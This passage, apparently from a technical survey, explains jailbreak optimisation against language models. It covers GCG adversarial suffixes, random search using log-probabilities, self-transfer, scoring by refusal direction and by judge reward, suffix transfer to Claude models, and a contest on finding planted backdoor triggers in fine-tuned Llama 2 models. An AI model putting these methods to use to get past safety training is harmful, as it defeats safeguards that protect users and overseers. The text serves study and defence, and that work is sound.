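For each Llama 2 request that the attack broke, it found about 12,300 different successful suffixes among at most 256,000 candidates, or about 5%. An answer had to pass both a refusal-phrase check and a trained classifier to count as harmful. Some of these successes could still be mistakes, because there were so many answers to check and the classifier had agreed with people only 95% of the time. A second test makes it unlikely that errors explain the whole result. It tried about 192,000 candidates on each of 100 other requests, 56 of them chosen because the attack had already failed on them. For 84 of the 100, no candidate counted as a success. If the checks had wrongly passed even a small share of answers to every request, nearly all 100 would have shown a success.

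Liao and Sun traced many low-loss failures to the first token. In these cases the loss was small for most of the phrase but large for its first word. The haiku target shows how this can happen, with two more invented suffixes:

| | Probability of "Sure" | Probability of each later token | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix C | 0.05 | 0.98 | 3.10 |
| Suffix D | 0.6 | 0.5 | 3.98 |

GCG would prefer C. But under C, a model that always picks its most likely token won't start with "Sure" if the first word of a refusal is more likely, so the high probabilities of the later tokens don't affect its output. Under D, the model does start with "Sure". Shallow safety training makes cases like C likely because it lowers the probability of an agreeable first word but barely changes the probabilities of the words after it.

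Liao and Sun tried to fix this by giving the first token more weight, but they still saw many such failures, so they kept collecting many candidates and testing each one. This works because the loss is better at guiding the search towards promising suffixes than at identifying the best one, but the model has to write an answer for every candidate.

An attack can also make the model begin with the target phrase and still fail. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Geisler, Wollschläger et al., 2025) gives an example in which GCG found a suffix that raised the probability of the target phrase above 60% on Gemma 1.1, but the model then completed the answer harmlessly. More iterations would have helped little, because the search had almost reached the best possible score.

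A developer may be able to widen this gap deliberately. *Snare* (2026) describes a defence that trains a model to mislead suffix searches. Its developers attacked the defended model with a version of GCG adapted to the defence. Between 1,000 and 4,000 steps, the average loss kept falling slowly, which would have looked like progress to an attacker watching only the loss, but the success rate stayed at 0.0%.

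### Scoring the model's internal state

One alternative is to measure refusal inside the model instead of predicting its first words. Earlier research found that a model's activations (the lists of numbers it computes as it processes text) differ in a consistent direction between harmful and harmless requests. Researchers find this refusal direction by subtracting the average activation for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones. Removing this direction from the activations largely stops the model from refusing.

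In *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*, Cakar, Guan and Kehe (2026) kept GCG's search but replaced the target loss with the strength of the activations along this direction. One version measured this strength at a single layer and token position, and another averaged it over all layers and positions. They ran each search for 200 steps on Llama 2 to find one suffix for many requests, then tested it on requests the search hadn't used.

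| Method | No refusal phrase | Llama Guard, a safety classifier | HarmBench judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| No suffix | 39% | 0% | 0% |
| GCG with target loss | 76% | 0% | 0% |
| Refusal direction, one layer and position | 84% | 6% | 4% |
| Refusal direction, everywhere | 91% | 9% | 1% |
| Erasing the direction inside the model | 98% | 54% | 62% |

Cakar and colleagues take the first column as evidence that their scores make the search much more efficient than the target loss does. The other columns give little support for this. The new suffixes removed most refusal phrases but hardly ever produced a harmful answer, and 39% of answers contained no refusal phrase even without a suffix. GCG never succeeded under the stricter judges in this short test, so the comparison is also weak evidence of how either score would perform in a longer search.

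Erasing the direction did lead to harmful answers, as the last row shows, so the direction matters. A suffix gives less control than erasing because it can lower the measured activation in ways that also confuse the model or change the subject, and the score doesn't penalise either effect.

There may also be more than one useful internal signal. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that researchers can tell from a model's activations whether an answer is harmful while the model is still writing it. The signal is clearest when they insert, partway through the answer, the marker that normally opens the model's turn, and it grows stronger as the answer gets longer. An agreeable opening can therefore change what a model writes without removing the internal signs of harm.

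### Scoring whole answers

Geisler and colleagues chose to score what the attacker wants. At each step, their attack has the model write answers, and a judge model rates how harmful each one is. The search then tries to maximise the expected rating:

E[Reward(y)], where y is an answer drawn from the model's own distribution

If the judge's rating is an accurate probability of harm, this quantity is the probability that the model gives a harmful answer. Unlike the target loss, it can't be high for a suffix that only produces "Sure" followed by a joke, unless the judge wrongly rates that answer as harmful.

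The attack cannot average over every possible answer, so it uses up to four. One is a random sample, and another is what the model writes when it always picks the most likely token. The third starts from an affirmative phrase or an earlier successful attack, and the fourth is the most likely harmful answer found so far, if there is one. The attack compares each answer's rating with the average rating of the others, then looks for token swaps that make the better-rated answers more likely and the worse-rated ones less likely.

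Suppose four answers receive ratings of 0, 0, 0.2 and 0.8, and each rating is compared with the average of the other three. The last is 0.73 above that average, so the search aims to make that answer more likely. Each answer rated 0 is 0.33 below, so the search steers away from both. The answer rated 0.2 is 0.07 below and has little influence. If all four ratings were 0, the differences would also be 0 and the search would have no direction, much like an attacker drawing random suffixes. Geisler and colleagues add a small constant to the calculation so that the search still moves away from harmless answers in that case.

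The experiments changed only the score and kept GCG's other settings. On HarmBench requests, the success rate roughly doubled for both Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. The experiments also tested a version of Llama 3 protected by circuit breakers, a defence that disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful content. There, the success rate rose from 2% to 50%, so testing only with the target loss would have made the defence seem much stronger than it was.

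Part of this gain comes from extra computation. For the same number of steps, the new score takes considerably more computing time, because each step generates and judges new answers of up to 128 tokens and compares every candidate suffix against up to four answers instead of one short phrase. The new score also depends more heavily on the judge, because a search that maximises a judge's ratings can find answers that exploit the judge's errors. The final success rate is more convincing if a different judge, or a person, checks the answers.

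## Greedy Coordinate Gradient, step by step

An attacker can use a score to rank suffixes but still has to decide which ones to score. Running the model on all of the about 640,000 single-token swaps at every step would take far too long, so GCG first uses the gradient of the target loss to narrow them down.

### One iteration

A language model turns every token into an embedding, a list of thousands of numbers that the rest of the model works on. The embeddings of the whole vocabulary form a table with one row per token, and multiplying a one-hot vector by this table picks out the row for its token. The loss therefore varies smoothly with the one-hot vector. For each position i in the suffix, GCG computes the gradient

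gᵢ = ∇ₑL(x₁:ₙ), where e is the one-hot vector of the token now at position i

A forward and a backward pass through the model produce such a list for every position at once, with one number per vocabulary token.

Ciosek and colleagues write out what these numbers estimate. If u is the embedding of the current token at position i, and E(v) is the embedding of a candidate token v, then

L(suffix with v at position i) − L(current suffix) ≈ (E(v) − u) · ∇ᵤL

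The right-hand side estimates the change in loss by extending the slope at the current embedding in a straight line to the candidate's embedding. It equals gᵢ[v] minus the entry of gᵢ for the current token. The subtracted entry is the same for every candidate at a given position, so GCG can rank the candidates there by gᵢ[v] alone. It shortlists the k tokens with the most negative values at each position.

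GCG then builds a batch of B candidate suffixes. For each one, it copies the current suffix, picks a position at random and replaces the token there with a random token from that position's shortlist. Every token on the shortlist is equally likely to be drawn, regardless of its rank.

Finally, GCG runs the model on every candidate and calculates its exact target loss. The candidate with the lowest loss becomes the new suffix:

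x₁:ₙ ← the candidate x̃ᵇ with the smallest L(x̃ᵇ), for b = 1, …, B

GCG does not compare the candidates with the current suffix. If every candidate is worse, it still moves to the one with the lowest loss, so the loss can rise from one iteration to the next. The random search of Andriushchenko and colleagues keeps the current suffix in that case.

Users normally send text to a model, not token numbers. If a swap puts "sun" directly before "flower", the software may encode the pair as the single token "sunflower", and the model receives a different input from the one GCG scored. Geisler and colleagues convert each candidate to text and back to tokens, and drop those that change, unless all of them do. They also exclude tokens with non-ASCII characters.

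### A toy example

Suppose the target is "Sure, here is a haiku", the suffix has two positions, and the vocabulary has four tokens. To keep the arithmetic short, each embedding is a single number: 0 for "stone", 1 for "river", 2 for "cloud" and 3 for "lamp". If u₁ and u₂ are the embeddings at the two positions, let the loss be

L = 3 + (u₁ − 1)² + 0.4(u₂ − 2)²

An attacker wouldn't know such a formula for a real model but could still compute the loss and its gradient. The search starts from "stone stone", where the loss is 5.6 and the slope is −2 in position 1 and −1.6 in position 2. Because "stone" is 0, the estimated change in loss from a swap is the slope in that position times the new token's number.

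| Swap | Estimated change | Exact change | Exact loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position 1, river | −2.0 | −1.0 | 4.6 |
| Position 1, cloud | −4.0 | 0.0 | 5.6 |
| Position 1, lamp | −6.0 | +3.0 | 8.6 |
| Position 2, river | −1.6 | −1.2 | 4.4 |
| Position 2, cloud | −3.2 | −1.6 | 4.0 |
| Position 2, lamp | −4.8 | −1.2 | 4.4 |

The swap with the lowest estimated loss is "lamp" in position 1. Its estimated loss is below zero, which is impossible for a negative log-probability, and making the swap raises the loss to 8.6. The slope is correct at "stone", but the loss reaches its minimum at "river" and then rises, so extending the slope in a straight line to "lamp" gives the wrong answer.

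With k = 2, the shortlist at each position contains "cloud" and "lamp". If the search tests all four swaps, it chooses "cloud" in position 2, which gives the lowest loss, even though that swap had the weakest estimate of the four.

The shortlist leaves out "river" in position 1, which would also have lowered the loss, but the search can still find it later. From "stone cloud", putting "cloud" in position 1 leaves the loss at 4.0, and GCG can make that move because it doesn't require a swap to lower the loss. With "cloud" in position 1, the slope there is +2, so the shortlist for that position becomes "stone" and "river". Choosing "river" reduces the loss to 3.0, the lowest possible.

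### The 2023 settings

Zou and colleagues ran the search for 500 iterations, with a suffix of 20 tokens, a shortlist of 256 tokens per position and a batch of 512 candidates. On Llama 2, which has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, each iteration narrows the choice as follows.

| Stage | Number of swaps | Share of all single swaps |
|---|---|---|
| All single-token swaps | 20 × 31,999, or about 640,000 | 100% |
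| Shortlisted by the gradient | 20 × 256 = 5,120 | 0.8% |
| Evaluated exactly | 512 | 0.08% |

Testing all 640,000 swaps once would take 2.5 times as many evaluations as the full 500-iteration search, which uses 256,000.

Each shortlisted swap has only about a 10% chance of being in the batch, so GCG misses the best one in most iterations. But the batch almost always includes a good one, since the chance that 512 random draws include at least one of the best 1% is 1 − 0.99⁵¹², or 99.4%.

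Computing the gradient adds little computation to each iteration. *Claudini* (2026), which compares many attack algorithms, uses a standard approximation in which a forward pass takes 2N arithmetic operations per token and a backward pass takes 4N, where N is the number of parameters outside the embedding table. The gradient requires one of each, for a total of 6N operations per token. This equals three evaluations, or less than 1% of the computation in an iteration with 512 evaluations.

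GCG can also search for one suffix that works on many requests. Zou and colleagues limit the size of each request's gradient so that none dominates, then add the gradients together to make the shortlist. They choose the candidate with the lowest total loss. They begin with one request and add another only when the suffix works on all those so far, which gave better results than using all the requests from the start. Gradients and losses from several models can be added in the same way if the models share a vocabulary, because their gradient lists then have the same length and order.

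### From HotFlip and AutoPrompt to GCG

Using gradients to shortlist replacements predates today's chatbots. HotFlip, a 2017 attack on text classifiers, used gradients with respect to one-hot vectors to decide which characters to swap. In 2020, AutoPrompt used the same kind of gradient to find prompts that draw out knowledge a language model already has.

GCG changes AutoPrompt in only one way, by comparing swaps at all positions in the same batch instead of testing a single position per step. In the toy example, an AutoPrompt step that picked position 1 could test only "cloud" and "lamp" there, and neither lowers the loss. GCG also tests swaps in position 2 and finds one that does.

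Zou and colleagues compared the two methods at the same batch size, along with two continuous methods, PEZ and GBDA. In the first test, the model had to produce an exact harmful string, and the adversarial tokens were the whole prompt. In the second, any reasonable attempt to carry out a harmful request counted as a success, and each request had its own suffix. In the third, they optimised one suffix on 25 requests and tested it on 100 new ones. The results date from 2023, as do the models tested, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B-Chat.

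| Method | Exact strings, Vicuna | Exact strings, Llama 2 | Single requests, Vicuna | Single requests, Llama 2 | New requests, Vicuna | New requests, Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GBDA | 0% | 0% | 4% | 0% | 6% | 0% |
| PEZ | 0% | 0% | 11% | 0% | 3% | 1% |
| AutoPrompt | 25% | 3% | 95% | 45% | 98% | 35% |
| GCG | 88% | 57% | 99% | 56% | 98% | 84% |

GCG's lead over AutoPrompt is largest when the target is an exact string. These strings averaged 16 tokens, and a single wrong token counted as a failure, so a moderately lower loss could produce many more matches. Getting the model to comply with a request in any wording is easier, and the two methods were close on that task. The difference between 56% and 45% on Llama 2 is 11 requests out of 100, which could be due to chance.

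GCG's lead on new requests to Llama 2, 84% against 35%, looks much more reliable, but each figure comes from a single suffix, so one lucky or unlucky search would affect all 100 results. Only repeated searches could show how much the rates vary.

The equal batch size may also have favoured GCG. Both methods used a batch of 512 and a shortlist of 256 tokens per position, but AutoPrompt draws from only one position's shortlist in each step, so it could test at most 256 different suffixes. Random draws with repeats would give AutoPrompt about 221 different suffixes per step on average, and would give GCG, which draws from 5,120 possible swaps, about 487. If the AutoPrompt runs sampled their candidates this way, part of GCG's advantage came from testing about twice as many different suffixes. Running AutoPrompt with a longer shortlist would show how large that part was.

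### Why the continuous methods failed

PEZ and GBDA adjust continuous numbers at all positions together, as in training a neural network, and turn the result into tokens, instead of swapping tokens one at a time. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (Akar, 2026) sets out PEZ step by step. PEZ keeps one adjustable embedding per position. At each step, it finds the nearest real tokens, computes the gradient at those tokens and uses it to move the adjustable embeddings. At the end, it rounds the embeddings to the nearest tokens to produce the suffix.

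GBDA instead keeps a probability distribution over the vocabulary at each position. It feeds the model a weighted mixture of embeddings, which it can adjust gradually, and later draws real tokens from the distribution. In the comparison above, Zou and colleagues ran 16 sequences at once with each continuous method and chose the best, but neither method produced a single exact string.

A mixture or an adjusted embedding can score well without matching any real token. Moving to the nearest token can then lose most of the improvement, which Cakar and colleagues call the projection gap. PEZ always measures the gradient at real tokens to avoid this loss, but the results above suggest that this isn't enough to find a good suffix. GCG has no projection gap because it only scores suffixes made of real tokens.

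### How much the gradient contributes

GCG can succeed even when its gradients are inaccurate, because the exact test discards most of the bad suggestions. *TAO-Attack* (2026) identifies one source of error. The estimated effect of a swap is the slope multiplied by the distance moved along it, so a token far from the current one can get a large estimate even if it lies mostly in another direction. This resembles the mistake with "lamp" in the toy example, where the estimate grew with distance but the real improvement didn't. In *TAO-Attack*'s experiments, giving direction more weight when choosing the shortlist raised the success rate and reduced the number of iterations.

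*ADAPT* (2026) measures the estimate's accuracy more directly, but on a different task, which is to find text that strongly activates a chosen feature inside a model. One experiment found helpful swaps without the gradient, then checked how highly GCG's estimate ranked them. Helpful swaps were overrepresented at the top of the ranking but spread almost evenly through the middle, so the estimate missed many of them. It was also biased towards some common tokens and regularly ranked others too low even though they lowered the loss.

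The gradient may also help decide which positions to change. *Exploiting the Index Gradients for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (2024) examined 1,000 iterations of GCG and found that the best swap usually replaced a token whose own gradient entry was positive. A positive entry means that giving the token slightly more weight would raise the loss, so the token is a natural candidate for removal. The paper's version of GCG changes only positions with positive entries, whereas the original chooses among all positions with equal probability.

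Ciosek and colleagues tested how well GCG works with an approximate gradient. They trained a linear model to predict the gradient from the activations at the language model's 18th layer. The training data consisted of 16,640 suffixes, which either came from GCG runs on 80 requests or differed by one token from a suffix that did. Their version of GCG used the predictions to shortlist 64 tokens per position but still tested the candidates exactly. Both this version and standard GCG ran for 25 iterations.

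| Model and test set | Exact gradient | Predicted gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, HarmBench | 49.4% | 50.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, JailbreakBench | 60.0% | 69.0% |
| Llama-2-7B, HarmBench | 17.2% | 19.4% |
| Llama-2-7B, JailbreakBench | 21.0% | 21.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, HarmBench | 5.0% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, JailbreakBench | 0% | 0% |

The predictions did about as well as exact gradients, though the confidence intervals overlap throughout, so the experiment could have missed a small advantage for either. In a separate experiment that changed embeddings instead of tokens, the predictions for Qwen2.5-3B had the right sign only 59% to 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If the predictions in the GCG experiment were similarly inaccurate, GCG can evidently tolerate considerable error. Ciosek and colleagues explain that the gradient only has to put enough useful swaps on the shortlist, since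 the exact test determines the final choice.

The predicted gradients also made the search 1.5 to 3 times faster. That is surprising if computing the exact gradient takes less than 1% of the arithmetic in an iteration. Memory use and other details of how the programs run probably account for much of the difference.

In *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (2026), Turbal, Metevier and colleagues report a result that suggests GCG can be sensitive to errors in the gradient. They attacked a version of Llama-3-8B whose weights had been rounded to four bits to save memory. GCG succeeded on none of 48 requests, compared with 25% on the unrounded model. They suggest that rounding makes the gradient less accurate. But GCG succeeded on 69% of requests to a similarly rounded Qwen model, so rounding doesn't always stop it. The runs also had a one-hour limit, so slower iterations on the rounded Llama model could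 have contributed to the failures.

A more direct test would keep GCG's exact evaluations and replace its shortlist with random swaps from the whole vocabulary. None of these experiments did that, and tests of blind random suffixes don't either, because they don't select suffixes by loss. *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation* came closest, but it also changed other parts of the attack.

The result of such a test would probably depend on how far the search had progressed. Suppose a shortlisted swap is four times as likely to lower the loss as a random one. The table shows the chance of finding at least one improvement among 512 candidates, for three invented rates.

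| Share of random swaps that help | Random candidates | Shortlisted candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.4% | nearly 100% |
| 0.1% | 40% | 87% |
| 0.01% | 5% | 19% |

As long as improvements are common, random candidates find one almost as reliably as candidates from the shortlist, although the shortlist might find larger ones. Once improvements become rare, the shortlist avoids most of the evaluations that random candidates would need. The experiment with predicted gradients ran for 25 iterations, so it may have been too short to show how much an accurate gradient helps late in a search.

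### Momentum and larger steps

Many researchers have altered GCG since 2023, usually one part at a time. Zhang and Wei (2024), in *Boosting Jailbreak Attack with Momentum*, average the gradient over past iterations before making the shortlist. If gₜ is the new gradient and μ is a number between 0 and 1, the average becomes

g ← μg + (1 − μ)gₜ

With μ = 0, this is ordinary GCG. Averaging might help most when one suffix has to work for many requests, because this version takes the gradient from one request at a time, and a swap that is good for one request may be bad for the next.

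The search ran for 20 passes, and any answer without a refusal phrase counted as a success. When one suffix was used for many requests, momentum raised the average success rate from 38.1% to 48.6% on Vicuna and from 58.7% to 61.9% on Mistral-7B. When each request had its own suffix, the best setting raised the rate only from 75.0% to 76.6% on Vicuna and from 83.8% to 87.2% on Mistral-7B.

The largest gain is uncertain. The rates with and without momentum on Vicuna come from five runs each, and the results with momentum varied widely (standard deviation of 15 percentage points). Zhang and Wei also tried four values of μ and picked the best, which tends to exaggerate the gain.

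GCG can also change several tokens in one iteration. *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (2025) describes I-GCG as combining the seven best single-token swaps into one update and starting from a suffix already optimised on an easy request. Combining swaps can save iterations if their effects add up, as they do in the toy example, where the two positions contribute separately to the loss. In a real model, two swaps that each lower the loss on their own might cancel out when made together.

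### Moving the tokens to the front

*Beyond Suffixes* (Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan, 2026) used GCG to find tokens that go before the request instead of after it. It tested 100 requests on each of five models, with GPT-4 as the judge.

| Model | Tokens before the request | Tokens after the request |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% | 45% |
| Mistral-7B | 71% | 94% |
| Llama-2-7B | 35% | 40% |
| Vicuna-7B | 83% | 91% |
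| DeepSeek-7B | 10% | 11% |

Neither the prefix nor the suffix position is better for every model, so a developer who tests only suffixes could underestimate the risk to a model like Qwen. Eddoubi and colleagues optimised tokens as prefixes. When they tried these tokens in both positions, the success rate on Vicuna rose from 83% to 99%. Part of this gain may come from having a second attempt.

### Relaxed tokens revisited

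Continuous methods have improved since PEZ and GBDA failed in the 2023 comparison. Cakar and colleagues developed Soft-GCG, which uses the same kind of weighted mixture as GBDA. Each position has an adjustable number φ for every token in the vocabulary. Soft-GCG adds random noise g and converts the results into weights:

weights = softmax((φ + g) / τ)

The softmax function turns any list of numbers into positive weights that add up to one. The temperature τ controls how even those weights are. Soft-GCG begins with a high temperature, so many tokens contribute to the mixture, and gradually lowers the temperature until nearly all the weight is on one token. Replacing the mixture with the token that has the highest φ at the end should then change the input very little, which is how the method is meant to close the projection gap.

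On Llama 2, Soft-GCG took about 2.5 minutes and GCG took 81 minutes on the same hardware, and Soft-GCG had the higher success rate. Soft-GCG avoids most of the computation because it doesn't need to test hundreds of candidates after computing each gradient. But Cakar and colleagues produced only one suffix per configuration in their long runs and counted any answer without a refusal phrase as a success, so the speed advantage is better established than the gain in harmful answers.

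Soft-GCG also did worse on larger models. On Google's Gemma 3 family, the success rate fell from 58% with 1 billion parameters to 34% with 4 billion and 0% with 12 billion. The smallest model, with 270 million parameters, scored 100%, but its answers had become incoherent. Gemma 3's vocabulary has about 262,000 tokens, eight times as many as Llama 2's, so Soft-GCG has to adjust far more numbers per position. This could make the whole family harder to attack, but it can't explain the decline with size because all the models share the same vocabulary.

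### Other proposals and other scores

Other variants keep the exact test but get their proposals from a second model. Turbal and colleagues use a diffusion language model, which fills in missing tokens using the text on both sides, and report 85% success on the rounded Llama-3-8B where GCG scored 0%. Their attack also generates a whole 80-token prompt and uses other models to help choose the final version, so the improvement can't be attributed to better proposals alone.

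The search can serve other purposes if the score changes. Akar kept GCG's procedure but looked for suffixes that would imitate a steering vector, a list of numbers that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. The suffixes almost perfectly reproduced the effect of a vector that makes the model answer in German. Suffixes meant to imitate a vector that suppresses refusal removed most refusal phrases, but had only partial success under the stricter HarmBench classifier.

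### Comparing variants on one budget

Most of these gains come from comparisons with ordinary GCG, each with its own models, requests and judge, so they don't show which variant is best. *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* compares methods on the same target models, with the same evaluator and 300 iterations each. The amount of computation can still differ, because one method may test hundreds of candidates per iteration while another updates a few continuous prompts.

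*Claudini* instead limits each optimiser to 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations, counted with the formula for forward and backward passes. For a model with 7 billion parameters outside the embedding table and an input and target of 100 tokens in total, evaluating one candidate takes 1.4 × 10¹² operations. An iteration of GCG with 512 candidates takes about 7.2 × 10¹⁴, so the limit would allow about 139 iterations, a little over a quarter of the 500 that Zou and colleagues used. A method that tests fewer candidates per iteration could run for more iterations.

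*Claudini* asks each method to make the model produce randomly chosen tokens, which measures how well the method lowers the loss without help from the way safety training works. Some methods lose an advantage on this task. DeGCG, for example, alternates between the first target token and the whole phrase, which makes sense when the first token is "Sure", because the rest of a compliant answer tends to follow, but not when the first token is random. *Claudini* also fixes the suffix length, which disables the part of Mask-GCG that removes unneeded tokens. Optimisers could therefore rank differently on this task than on harmful requests.

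## Random search guided by log-probabilities

GCG needs the model's weights to shortlist swaps. Random search doesn't use a shortlist, so an attacker can run it through any interface that returns log-probabilities. The general method dates from the 1960s. Andriushchenko and colleagues chose it because it is simple and had already worked well in attacks on image classifiers.

### Blind proposals, selective keeping

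The search starts with a suffix of 25 tokens and repeats three steps:

1. Replace a few neighbouring tokens, at a random position, with random ones.
2. Run the model on the new suffix and read off the log-probability of an agreeable first word, usually "Sure".
3. Keep the new suffix if that log-probability has risen, and otherwise return to the old one.

Andriushchenko and colleagues allowed up to 10,000 iterations and ten fresh starts per request, though one start was usually enough.

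Random search chooses new tokens at random, but it applies them to the best suffix found so far. In the RandomToken attack that He and colleagues used, by contrast, a failed round has no effect on the next. Keeping the best suffix helps only because each proposal leaves most of it unchanged. If every proposal replaced all the tokens, nothing would carry over between iterations.

A simplified example shows how much work this can save. Suppose a five-token suffix succeeds only if each position holds one particular token out of 1,000. Blind drawing would take 1,000⁵, or 10¹⁵, attempts on average. Suppose instead that the score rises with every correct token and the search changes one token at a time. Starting with all five wrong, the search needs an average of 1,000 evaluations to correct the first token and 5,000 to correct the last, for a total of about 11,400 across all five. Real models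 differ from this example because the effect of one token depends on the others and many different suffixes may succeed.

### How much of the 100% belongs to the search

The long hand-written prompt around the request helps the random search. Andriushchenko and colleagues developed the prompt's rules one at a time on GPT-3.5 Turbo and adapted the prompt to some of the other models, but not to individual requests. They also tested the prompt alone to separate its effect from that of the search. The table shows the share of 50 requests for which GPT-4, as the judge, gave the answer the highest possible score. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, and a dash means there is no separate result.

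| Model | Prompt alone | With random search | With search and self-transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100% | – | – |
| Nemotron-4-340B | 100% | – | – |
| Phi-3-Mini | 90% | 100% | – |
| Mistral-7B | 70% | 100% | – |
| Gemma-7B | 20% | 84% | 100% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 28% | – | 96% |
| GPT-4o, custom prompt | 72% | – | 100% |

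For Llama-2-7B with random search, the text of the paper gives 48% where its tables give 50%, a difference of one request.

How much the search adds to the final success rate depends on the model. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Nemotron complied with every request when given the prompt alone. The search added five successes on Phi-3 and all 50 on Llama-3-8B.

Even on Llama-3-8B, the prompt may have been essential. It scored 0% by itself, never producing a full answer, but it could still have made "Sure" likely enough for the search to succeed. The results for GPT-4o suggest that something like this happens. With the default prompt, GPT-4o complied with no requests, and adding random search barely helped. The team then wrote a custom prompt, using the log-probabilities to refine it by hand on a single request. This prompt succeeded on 36 of the 50 requests with no automatic search. Search and self-transfer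 together accounted for the other 14.

Changing the prompt also changed the results on other models. On Llama-2-7B, search and self-transfer with the main prompt had an attack success rate of 100% as judged by GPT-4 and 90% by the refusal-phrase rule. With a prompt built around an example answer, the rates were 76% and 16%. On R2D2, a chat model trained against GCG suffixes, the example-based prompt did better, reaching 90% without any search, while the main prompt reached 12% after search.

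Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, tested their own implementation of the attack on 300 HarmBench requests and ten models. They gave every model Llama 2's safety instructions as its system prompt and used the HarmBench classifier as the judge. The attack succeeded 89% of the time on average, so its high success rate does not depend on the original 50 requests or on GPT-4's judgement. It reached 82% on Llama-2-7B but only 46% on Gemma-7B, where Andriushchenko and colleagues had reported 100% without a system prompt. With the safety instructions in place, Gemma quickly became likely to begin with the target token but often refused immediately afterwards, which a search that scores only the first token can't detect.

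### Self-transfer

Self-transfer means starting the search on a hard request from a suffix that random search found for an easier one. On Llama-2-7B, it raised the number of successes from 25 to 50.

When the search starts from an arbitrary suffix, "Sure" may be so unlikely that few random changes help, and the search can run out of iterations before making progress. A suffix that has worked on another request probably contains tokens that favour agreement whatever the subject, so the search can keep those tokens and adjust the rest. Often the suffix works on the new request unchanged. When the search started from such a suffix, most requests to Llama-3-8B needed fewer than 200 iterations.

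The low counts exclude the work of writing the prompt by hand and first finding a suffix for the easier request. Boreiko and colleagues point out that a look-up table of ready-made jailbreaks would count as an attack requiring no computation, and that attacks using prepared prompts and suffixes similarly understate the work involved. They also expect developers to patch newer models against these prompts and suffixes, which would force attackers to repeat the work.

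Self-transfer also makes the results for different requests less independent. If most of the 50 searches start from the same suffix, one lucky discovery could raise the success rate for all of them. Boreiko and colleagues found that the successful suffixes for Vicuna-13B used the same small set of token pairs for nearly every request, so the search had explored very little. A 100% success rate is therefore better evidence that an attacker can reuse a good start than that random search reliably finds one. Other methods can use self-transfer too, as the GCG variant I-GCG does.

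### What the interface has to reveal

OpenAI began returning log-probabilities through its interface in December 2023. Two earlier attacks, including the one in *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation*, had relied on a setting that lets users make chosen tokens more or less likely. OpenAI later changed the setting so that it no longer affected the reported log-probabilities, and both attacks stopped working. It could also restrict random search by withholding log-probabilities, as Anthropic did in 2024.

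Noise in the log-probabilities also makes random search less effective. Andriushchenko and colleagues sent the same query to GPT-4 Turbo 1,000 times, with a fixed random seed and temperature set to zero, and still got varying log-probabilities for the first token. Because of this variation, a new suffix can score higher without being any better. Suppose repeated readings for an unchanged suffix have a standard deviation of 0.2. After 100 proposals that make no real difference, the highest reading will be about 0.5 above the true value. If the search compares every new reading with that record, it will reject most suffixes whose real improvement is smaller than 0.5. Averaging four readings per suffix would halve the noise but require four times as many queries. Despite the noise, the attack on GPT-4 Turbo reached a 96% success rate, though the prompt and self-transfer contributed to that result.

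When an interface returns only text, without log-probabilities, an attacker can still search for a suffix on another model and reuse it. Andriushchenko and colleagues tried suffixes from GPT-4 on Anthropic's Claude models. They also tested the hand-written prompt without a suffix, so readers can estimate how much the suffix added. The table gives success rates for one attempt per request, with the prompt's rules in the system message.

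| Model | Prompt alone | Prompt with suffix from GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Instant 1.2 | 70% | 40% |
| Claude 2.0 | 92% | 90% |
| Claude 2.1 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0% | 68% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 2% | 70% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 48% | 96% |

The suffix made the attack much more successful on three models. It had no effect on Claude 2.1 and Claude 3 Opus, even after 100 attempts, and seems to have made the attack on Claude Instant less successful. Withholding log-probabilities prevented a direct search on all seven models but did not reliably protect them from suffixes found on other models.

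### A contest with a smaller search space

A 2024 contest tested random search on a related problem, with random suffixes as one of the baselines. The organisers fine-tuned five copies of Llama-2-7B to refuse harmful requests and planted a different secret trigger in each (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024, *Competition Report*). They added the trigger to a quarter of the harmful prompts in the training data and marked compliance as the preferred answer to those prompts. The models then refused harmful requests unless the prompt ended with the trigger.

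For each of five models, contestants had to find a string of 5 to 15 tokens that would produce harmful answers to any request. A separate reward model scored the answers for safety, giving lower scores to more harmful ones. A contestant's total score was the sum of the average scores for the five models.

Andriushchenko and colleagues entered with a random search that used the reward model's score in place of the probability of "Sure". Searching the full vocabulary of 32,001 tokens was very inefficient, so they narrowed it. They reasoned that the trigger's tokens had appeared unusually often in training, which should have moved their embeddings further than those of other tokens. All five models came from the same base model, so the team could compare their embeddings and keep, for each model, only the tokens whose embeddings differed most from those in every other model. This left 33 to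 62 candidates for four models and 480 for the fifth.

The team searched for triggers of five tokens. With the full vocabulary, there are about 3 × 10²² possible triggers, and each has 160,000 neighbours that differ by one token. With 62 candidate tokens, there are about 900 million triggers, each with only 305 neighbours. A random search that changes one token at a time can try all 305 within a few thousand evaluations, so it is unlikely to miss an improvement.

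| Suffix | Total score |
|---|---|
| None | 12.66 |
| Random triggers | 4.20 |
| Random search over the reduced list | −30.22 |
| Winning entry, with gradients for two models | −33.41 |
| True triggers | −37.48 |

The scores come from slightly different sets of requests, but the totals without a trigger were similar on all of them (12.05 to 12.66). The random triggers, averaged over five draws per model, lowered the total by about a sixth as much as the true triggers did. Some of the drop from random triggers may have come from muddled answers that the reward model rated as less safe. Triggers found by random search over the reduced list lowered the total by about 85% as much as the true triggers.

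The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the search from the effect of the shorter token list, because it includes no scores for random triggers drawn from that list or for random search over the full vocabulary. A substantial part of the improvement could come from knowing which tokens to use, especially for the models with only a few dozen candidates.

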